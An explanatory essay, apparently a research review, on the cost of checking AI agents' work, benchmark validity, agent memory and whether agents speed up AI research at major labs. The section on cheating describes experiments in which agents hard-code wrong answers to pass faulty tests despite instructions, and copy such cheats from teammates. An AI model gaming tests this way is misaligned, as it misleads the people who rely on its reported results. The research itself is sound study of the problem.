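The time lost to a missed failure also determines when people can stop checking. Checking is worth the time as long as (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *T*) is greater than *v*. If a missed failure wastes ten hours, the half-hour check stops being worthwhile once the agent succeeds on 91% of reports. That threshold rises to 99.4% if a missed failure wastes 100 hours, and to 99.94% if it wastes 1,000. Better models could therefore let people stop checking routine work fairly soon, but work where mistakes do more damage could still need checking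 for years.

The person who decides whether to check an agent's work may not be the one who bears the consequences of its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose doing the task takes the worker 2 units of effort. Delegating without checking saves that effort, and the worker loses only 1.4 units from the 10-percentage-point drop in the success rate, so a worker who is poor at spotting errors is better off not checking. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort.

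A worker who caught 60% of the AI's errors could raise the success rate to about 81%, above what the worker or the AI could achieve alone. In this theoretical model of rational workers, people switch abruptly between ways of working, so two people with nearly the same ability to spot errors can behave very differently. An employer can't use the model to estimate how many of its staff would behave this way.

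### Code that passes its tests

Checking should be easiest in software, where a computer can run the tests in seconds. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes giving an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read the code from 15 attempts closely and found that none could be added to the project without changes.

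Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The attempts that failed the tests had missing documentation and untidy formatting at similar rates, so passing the tests was little indication of the quality of the rest of the work.

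All of the attempts had some value, though. METR's staff estimated that a person could make the four usable in 26 minutes each, and all 15 in an average of 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who didn't work on the projects. When a person repairs failed work, delegation saves time if specifying, checking and repairing the work take less time than doing it. With 78 minutes to do the task and 42 to repair the agent's version, specifying and checking must take less than 36 minutes in total.

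METR (2026) asked four programmers who maintain three well-known projects to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five models had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

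The reviewers' decisions were inconsistent. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. Measured against this baseline, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with automatic tests.

The reviewers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke something else, or were badly written by the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem than its predecessor did. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only in code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in that area. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on this benchmark was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but about eight minutes when judged by the reviewers, though the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for either figure to be precise.

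The agents had one attempt and no comments from the reviewers, whereas a programmer would normally revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results barely show whether the gap between test scores and reviewers' scores is shrinking. Reviewers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference in growth is not statistically significant when METR counts only the leading model at each date.

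OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, because material from the benchmark had ended up in models' training data. Some of its tests are also too strict, like the faulty ones in the old SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's review of coding benchmarks explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change.

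A newer benchmark tries to score what a reviewer would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects built for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A solution scores zero if it has any fault the maintainer would reject it for. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A later version also gives zero to agents that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

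One of the tasks was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The program prints the correct text, so a test of its output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved. To see the problem, a person has to think about how the program might change in the future.

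### Timing programmers with and without AI

Researchers can avoid estimating each part of the delegation formula by timing people who do real work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

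The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected them to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger time savings.

Checking the AI's work was part of the reason for the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up the AI's output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and about 11 of those were spent on this reviewing and cleanup. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped less because the programmers knew their projects well, and because the projects were large and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

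The models are now far out of date, so the size of the slowdown is only of historical interest, but programmers may still make the same misjudgement with newer models. People usually decide whether to delegate by guessing how often the agent will succeed and how long checking will take, and these programmers were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people report how much faster AI makes them.

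METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. The first ranges from 38% less time to 9% more, and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

The bigger problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

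A trial can miss nearly all of AI's benefit if programmers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks. Seven take two hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 74 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

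There is some evidence that this happened. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If tasks of that kind were the ones missing from the trial, its results are too low. METR also thinks they are too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

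Agents also make it harder to say how long a task takes, because many programmers now work on something else while an agent runs. The delegation formula includes only the person's time. Someone who supervises three agents at once could save a lot of time even if every task took longer from start to finish.

Other ways of measuring the gain have different weaknesses. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken its staff without AI. For seven people, the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the true gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic implies that its researchers are more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which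 the reviews of AI code put in doubt.

If code quality has fallen, someone else may be doing the extra checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. In May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros has a commercial interest in such figures, and the data don't establish that AI caused the problems. They are consistent with programmers saving time on writing code by giving their colleagues more to review.

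### AI judges

If a second model could check the first one's work, a person would need to spend very little time checking. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its automated judge inspected the agent's files and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human judges, at about 3%. Then they tried it on two newer models.

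| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge recognised every good piece of work by GPT-5.5, about 65% of the work it accepted was bad. Bad work outnumbered good work by 15 to one, so wrongly accepting just one bad piece in eight was enough to produce that result.

The judge also let through more bad work as the agents improved. It can't have accepted more than about 3% of the earlier models' bad work, since it accepted only about 3% of all their work. It accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work. The Center for AI Safety says this is because inspecting these projects properly requires skilled use of professional software, which agents are still bad at. A fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture could therefore get past the judge.

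The judge did rank the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it could help researchers track progress. It is less clear that it could help a client choose between two logos, because comparing models' average results over many projects is easier than comparing two pieces of work.

Automated grading matched human judgment more closely on office work. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But agreement rates don't show whether a grader is too strict or too generous overall. Errors in both directions can still average out, whereas the freelance judge was too generous to both new models.

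### Cheating that spreads between agents

Spot checks are a common way to reduce checking. A manager who finds no problems in 50 results may reasonably trust the next 500, as long as one agent's mistakes don't affect another's. Vaid (2026) tested this assumption in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it.

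Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. A typical cheat was to add a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which the harness labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

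Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had caught them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, a much better result than the freelance judge's. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. The code was labeled as rejected, but it still showed them a method that worked on the tests. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record, but has not yet tested whether that helps.

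In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

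Finding no cheating in a sample of one team's work is weak evidence about another team that has seen a cheat accepted. It may also be weak evidence about the same team a few rounds later.

The experiments made cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them and used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for most of the agents. The choice of model matters a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. But in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

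### Where checking is cheap

When a program can check the result completely, as a proof checker can in mathematics, a person spends almost no time checking, and an agent can be worth using even if it usually fails. If a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to describe, using the agent saves time on average when it succeeds in more than about 8% of cases.

Most work doesn't come with such a check, and building one can take a lot of time. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, partly on turning their standards into rules that software could apply. If an automatic check saves a person an hour and a half each time, it makes up for 40 hours of preparation after 27 uses. That is worthwhile for an insurer that processes thousands of similar claims, but not for someone who needs a single market analysis.

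AI reviewers can also be useful without being good enough to have the final say. Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's work on GDPval by telling it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before finishing. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. When another copy of GPT-5 also picked the best of four attempts, experts preferred GPT-5's work about 5 percentage points more often.

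FrontierCode combines ordinary tests with AI graders that look for particular faults, such as changes to unrelated files. Cognition says that it wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. The company has an interest in making its own benchmark look good, but the approach makes sense, because AI reviewers seem to do better when told which fault to look for than when asked to judge whether a client would be happy. The critic agent that helped in the July freelance tests is a partial exception.

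An AI reviewer can save a person a lot of time by screening an agent's work first, even if it misses some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 30% of its attempts at a three-hour task right, and the task takes 15 minutes to describe and an hour to check. Delegating it loses the person 21 minutes on average. If an AI reviewer screens the attempts, accepting all the good ones and 12% of the bad ones, and the agent retries until one passes, the person receives good work 78% of the time and saves an hour and six minutes on average. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the mistakes that get past the AI reviewer are likely to be the ones that take a person longest to find.

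## Whether agents can learn a job and use judgment

A manager who corrects a new employee's work usually has less to correct each month. An agent improves this way only if the corrections carry over to its later sessions, and current methods carry over just some of them. Agents are also worse at work that needs judgment than at coding or mathematics, probably in large part because developers can train a model much more cheaply on tasks that a program can score. Models are getting better at judgment, but researchers have few good measurements of how fast.

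### How agents carry knowledge forward

Chen and colleagues separate three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can process at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. Even a model with a huge context window has no long-term memory if every session starts empty. Developers can add memory through the harness or, less often, by retraining the model.

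Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On Monday the manager tells the agent to hold every invoice from Ashdown Timber until Rosa at the yard confirms it, because the yard sometimes charges twice for delivery. The table shows what could happen to that instruction.

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The whole conversation, word for word | Everything, once the session ends or the window fills up |
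| Summary of earlier work | A short version, such as "check timber invoices for double charges" | Rosa's name and the reason for the rule |
| Notes saved to files | Whatever it wrote down, which other copies of the agent can also use | Whatever it left out |
| Search over past records | Every old message | A message that the search misses, perhaps because the manager wrote "the yard" and never "Ashdown" |
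| Retraining | General habits from many corrected invoices | Most one-off instructions, including this one |

A long context window is the simplest method, but it fills up quickly. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each step would fill a million-token window in 1,000 steps. If each message from the manager led to ten actions, as in a typical Claude Code session, the window would be full after about 100 messages.

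Summaries save space, but they often leave out reasons. Claude Code undid Dwarkesh Patel's hard-won improvements because its summary left out the reasons for them. The building firm's agent might likewise keep holding Ashdown's invoices long after the yard has fixed its billing, because its summary included the rule but not the reason.

Notes are easier to correct, since the manager can open the file and delete a line. But notes preserve bad lessons as well as good ones. In Vaid's experiments, agents learned to cheat from code that their teammates had left in a shared record. And in tests by Khanal and colleagues, memory didn't improve any of ten models' scores on long tasks.

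Retraining changes the model's internal numbers, so what the model learns takes up no room in the context window. But retraining needs many examples and can weaken older skills, and nobody can delete one outdated lesson as they could a line in a file. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied were not retrained.

New employees also forget things and rely on notes, but over a few months they learn a great deal that they never write down. A clerk who has handled several hundred invoices may notice that one looks wrong before working out why. The clerk also learns which mistakes the manager minds and when a particular colleague is easiest to reach. In METR's repair experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, which suggests how much this familiarity can help. An agent with good notes is in much the same position as a contractor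 with an excellent handover document.

Agents do have some advantages over a new employee. They can read a company's manuals in minutes, and a firm with 50 branches could warn 50 agents about the double charge by editing one shared file.

### Experiments with a series of related tasks

To test whether an agent learns, researchers have to separate learning from the ability it started with. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this by running the same subtasks in two ways. It has five series of 100 subtasks, drawn from about 30,000 tasks and arranged by difficulty and by how much the skills from one could help with another. In one version, the agent gets feedback after each subtask and can write or revise reusable skills for the next, and in the other it does each subtask independently. If one agent solves 80 subtasks in both versions and another solves 50 independently but 60 with feedback and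 reusable skills, only the second has learned anything useful, even though it is the weaker agent.

Researchers also need to know whether an improvement came from the model or from the memory system. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on unfamiliar games, using the same harness and memory format for all. It then keeps the model fixed and compares memory methods. One method discards everything after each attempt, which shows how well the model plays without memory of earlier attempts.

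Memory can also hurt an agent when the job changes. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests agents in six fields on series of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. One series involves a database with obscure naming conventions. An agent that works them out should find later questions easier, but partway through, the database moves to a new system and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. The building firm's agent would face the same problem when the timber yard fixed its billing.

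*MetaClaw* (2026) resembles a job more closely, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. In the 30-day part, the agent answers 10 to 15 questions a day and gets the result of each one with the next question, which is faster feedback than most employees get. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning research, measuring how earlier projects change an agent's starting point, the experiments it tries and its final result. Measuring these separately is useful because an agent might start well by copying its last solution and then explore too little to improve on it.

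*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports low scores on professional work. More than 50 experts built its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. Later levels build on experience from earlier ones. A separate agent grades the work against human-written criteria. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

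Those two figures don't show how much the system learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five levels in 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵) and clear 46% of the levels overall, almost the same as the best system. That system may have learned a lot while the levels got harder, or it may have learned very little. Early mistakes also lower the score heavily, because an agent that fails the first level can't try the other four.

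Part of learning a job is finding out which information matters. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tests this in a simulated company whose records existed before anyone wrote the tasks. For each task, an expert picked out relevant files, as the designers of most benchmarks do. Agents met 76.7% of the marking criteria with the experts' files, but 68.0% when they had everything the employee doing the job could see. The share of criteria they failed rose by more than a third, from 23.3% to 32.0%.

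This is good evidence that benchmarks make work easier by selecting the files in advance. It is also mildly encouraging, since agents still met about two thirds of the criteria without that help. But everything they needed was presumably somewhere in the company's records, which isn't true of most jobs.

Agents improve over a single long task when they get plenty of feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives them at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which took human experts 57.2 hours on average, and tracks their scores as they work. Over about 38,000 hours of runs, the average score followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. In the steep middle of such a curve, going from three hours to six raises the score about as much as going from six to twelve.

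*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles roughly every three months. If each doubling halves the time agents need to make the same progress, an improvement that takes 12 hours today would take 45 minutes a year from now. Some of the improvement may come from searching rather than learning, because an agent that tries many things and keeps the best result will also score higher over time. Agents also lose what they learn in one run unless the harness saves it.

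### Why training favours checkable tasks

Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics skills largely through reinforcement learning. In a simple version, a model attempts the same task eight times and a program scores each attempt. If three attempts succeed, the developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make the choices in those three more likely. If all eight fail, or nobody can tell which succeeded, the developers don't know which choices to reinforce.

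Training involves scoring many attempts, so each score has to be cheap. If a set of software tests costs one cent to run, scoring a million attempts costs $10,000. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review an agent's work for GDPval, so a million such reviews at $50 an hour would cost about $91 million. An AI grader would be cheaper, but if it overrates work as much as the automated judge in the freelance tests did, developers would be training the model to produce work that only looks good.

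The quality of some work also takes too long to become clear. A company might need a year to find out whether a new pricing plan works, and even then the result could be misleading, because a bad plan could look good if the company's main competitor went bankrupt that year.

Long tasks are harder to learn from even when the final score is accurate. If an agent fails after 200 steps, the score doesn't show which step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues found this difficulty throughout the research on long tasks, and researchers usually respond by scoring individual steps as well. They warn that this can distort both training and testing if the two rely on the same idea of progress. For example, if developers reward a research agent for each source it opens and then test it by counting its sources, its score would rise even if its reports were no better.

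Progress has sped up on tasks that suit this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: a general index of AI capabilities, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was a split between older models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

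Epoch AI cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. But the study barely covered work that is hard to check, so it doesn't show that progress on such work is slow.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration even though a program can score its tasks too, which complicates the explanation. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, models improve faster on easily checked tasks only when developers train them for those tasks or similar ones. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

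### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These statements are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful design has to be better than that. But neither article explains the scale, and a summary line on Faisal's says that no model cleared the bar. The safest reading is that the best designs have become much better but METR still had no use for them.

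People often fall short of that standard too. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, was designed by people, and most of its public tasks later had to be repaired or dropped. A designer has to anticipate how a score could mislead, but the flaws may appear only after many people have used the test.

The change in evaluation design suggests that models are improving at work that is hard to score. But METR had only a few judgment tasks, too few to show a reliable trend. Faisal reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

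OpenAI reported a similar difference in the same week, according to Newsroom America. It said its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks were more difficult and harder to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to judgment.

### Whether judgment is catching up

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and gives examples from several fields:

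- In philosophy, the nonprofit Redwood Research compares models' scores for over a thousand arguments with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- In AI research, one benchmark tests "research taste" by having models design experiments. Better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.
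- In law, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a difficult benchmark in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.
- In finance, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what highly qualified staff had needed weeks or months to do.

These examples are strong evidence that progress extends beyond code and mathematics. They are weaker evidence that every kind of judgment is improving quickly, because researchers had to turn judgment into something they could measure. The research-taste benchmark measures how efficiently a model reaches a goal set by someone else, but choosing a worthwhile goal may be a different skill. A model could also learn to score arguments as philosophers do without being able to produce a good new one. Griffin's comment is about real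 work, but it is one executive's impression.

Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. He gives two reasons to expect the improvement to continue. Tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on those that are harder to check, but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn on checkable tasks to other work.

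The second reason is harder to test. A model that learns to look for mistakes in a proof may also become better at finding flaws in a business plan. But practice with proofs may not help much if the plan depends on whether customers will tolerate a price rise. Models have become better at designing evaluations, which suggests that some skills do carry over, unless developers have also trained them on similar work.

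If Todd's estimate of a two-year lag is right, agents' judgment in late 2028 will be about as good as their coding is now. Employers could then give agents much more of the work they now keep for people. This could happen sooner if researchers find a more efficient way for models to learn. Todd thinks finding one is probably a checkable task, so AI might do it in as little as a year. Patel's forecast that AI will soon learn on the job relies on a similar idea.

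An agent that learned better would need fewer corrections, but somebody would still have to make them. If nobody at the building firm notices that Ashdown has charged for delivery twice, the agent will learn that paying the invoice was correct.

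## Whether completed tasks add up to more output

AI companies delegate more of their work to agents than anyone else does, and agents now finish a good deal of it alone. Whether this speeds up the companies' research is less clear. METR thinks it does at Anthropic, but Google found no significant speed-up in its own research. In the wider economy, productivity and employment figures show little change that agents could explain. But the figures would probably look similar this early even if agents were going to be very valuable.

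### Running time and results at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' combined running time was less than the time staff worked.

This figure measures how long agents run, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. For every eight hours a person works, agents run for a combined 24.8 hours, including any helpers they start. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but running time doesn't measure output. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed test adds a full workday to the total, while one that finishes a hard task in 20 minutes adds about 4% of a workday.

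Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. Some of the increase may come from more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

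The share of tasks that agents complete is more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's second report, from November. In October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, up from 23% in March. The completion rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

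OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varies so much between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents getting any better.

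Agents may have finished some of the other 75% of the coding tasks after a person helped, although Udinmwen (2026) describes them as failures in a summary line of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Help is common on long tasks. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because an intern can get help and the definition has no minimum success rate.

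It is harder to show that all this work produces better research. The November report, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), lists three outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and a benchmark index. Researchers can write more code and run more experiments without discovering anything. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Agents still do very little of the high-level planning, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

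Computing power may be another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. If so, an agent that writes experiments faster mainly makes the queue longer. Agents can still help by catching a faulty training run before it wastes computing power, and monitoring is one of the things they do best.

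Some signs suggest that agents have removed real obstacles. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, so the people who answered questions there presumably have more time for other work.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them. A ten-person team that would rather have six people with agents than ten without must think agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. This is weak evidence of the actual gain, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. OpenAI's interviewees also complained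 about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether research is speeding up at Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives some of the figures. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

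Within five months, AI went from making under half of Google's code changes to making nearly all of them, but research as a whole did not speed up significantly. This is about the clearest case so far of completed work not producing more output. It fits Narayanan's argument that writing code is only part of software engineering. But the finding doesn't rule out a small speed-up. Google reports it in a chapter on the risk of losing control of AI, where "significant" may mean large enough to be dangerous.

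A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models in five weeks.

Both accounts could be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI may have begun to help more after Google collected the data for its report. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would help explain the frequent releases whether or not AI is helping to improve itself. Press reports of Kavukcuoglu's remarks include no measurement of AI's contribution, so the October report is better evidence.

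Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads was 26% in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's unattended success rates. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used in the index.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is more independent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

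Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that scores may have made a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, then grown 1.63 times as fast as before.

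METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, taking away 80% of the increase would leave it at about 1.2 times that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff as a whole did not agree on how much was due to AI.

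Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Research as a whole could still be going only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. They still have to wait for the training runs, and most of the new ideas may be useless.

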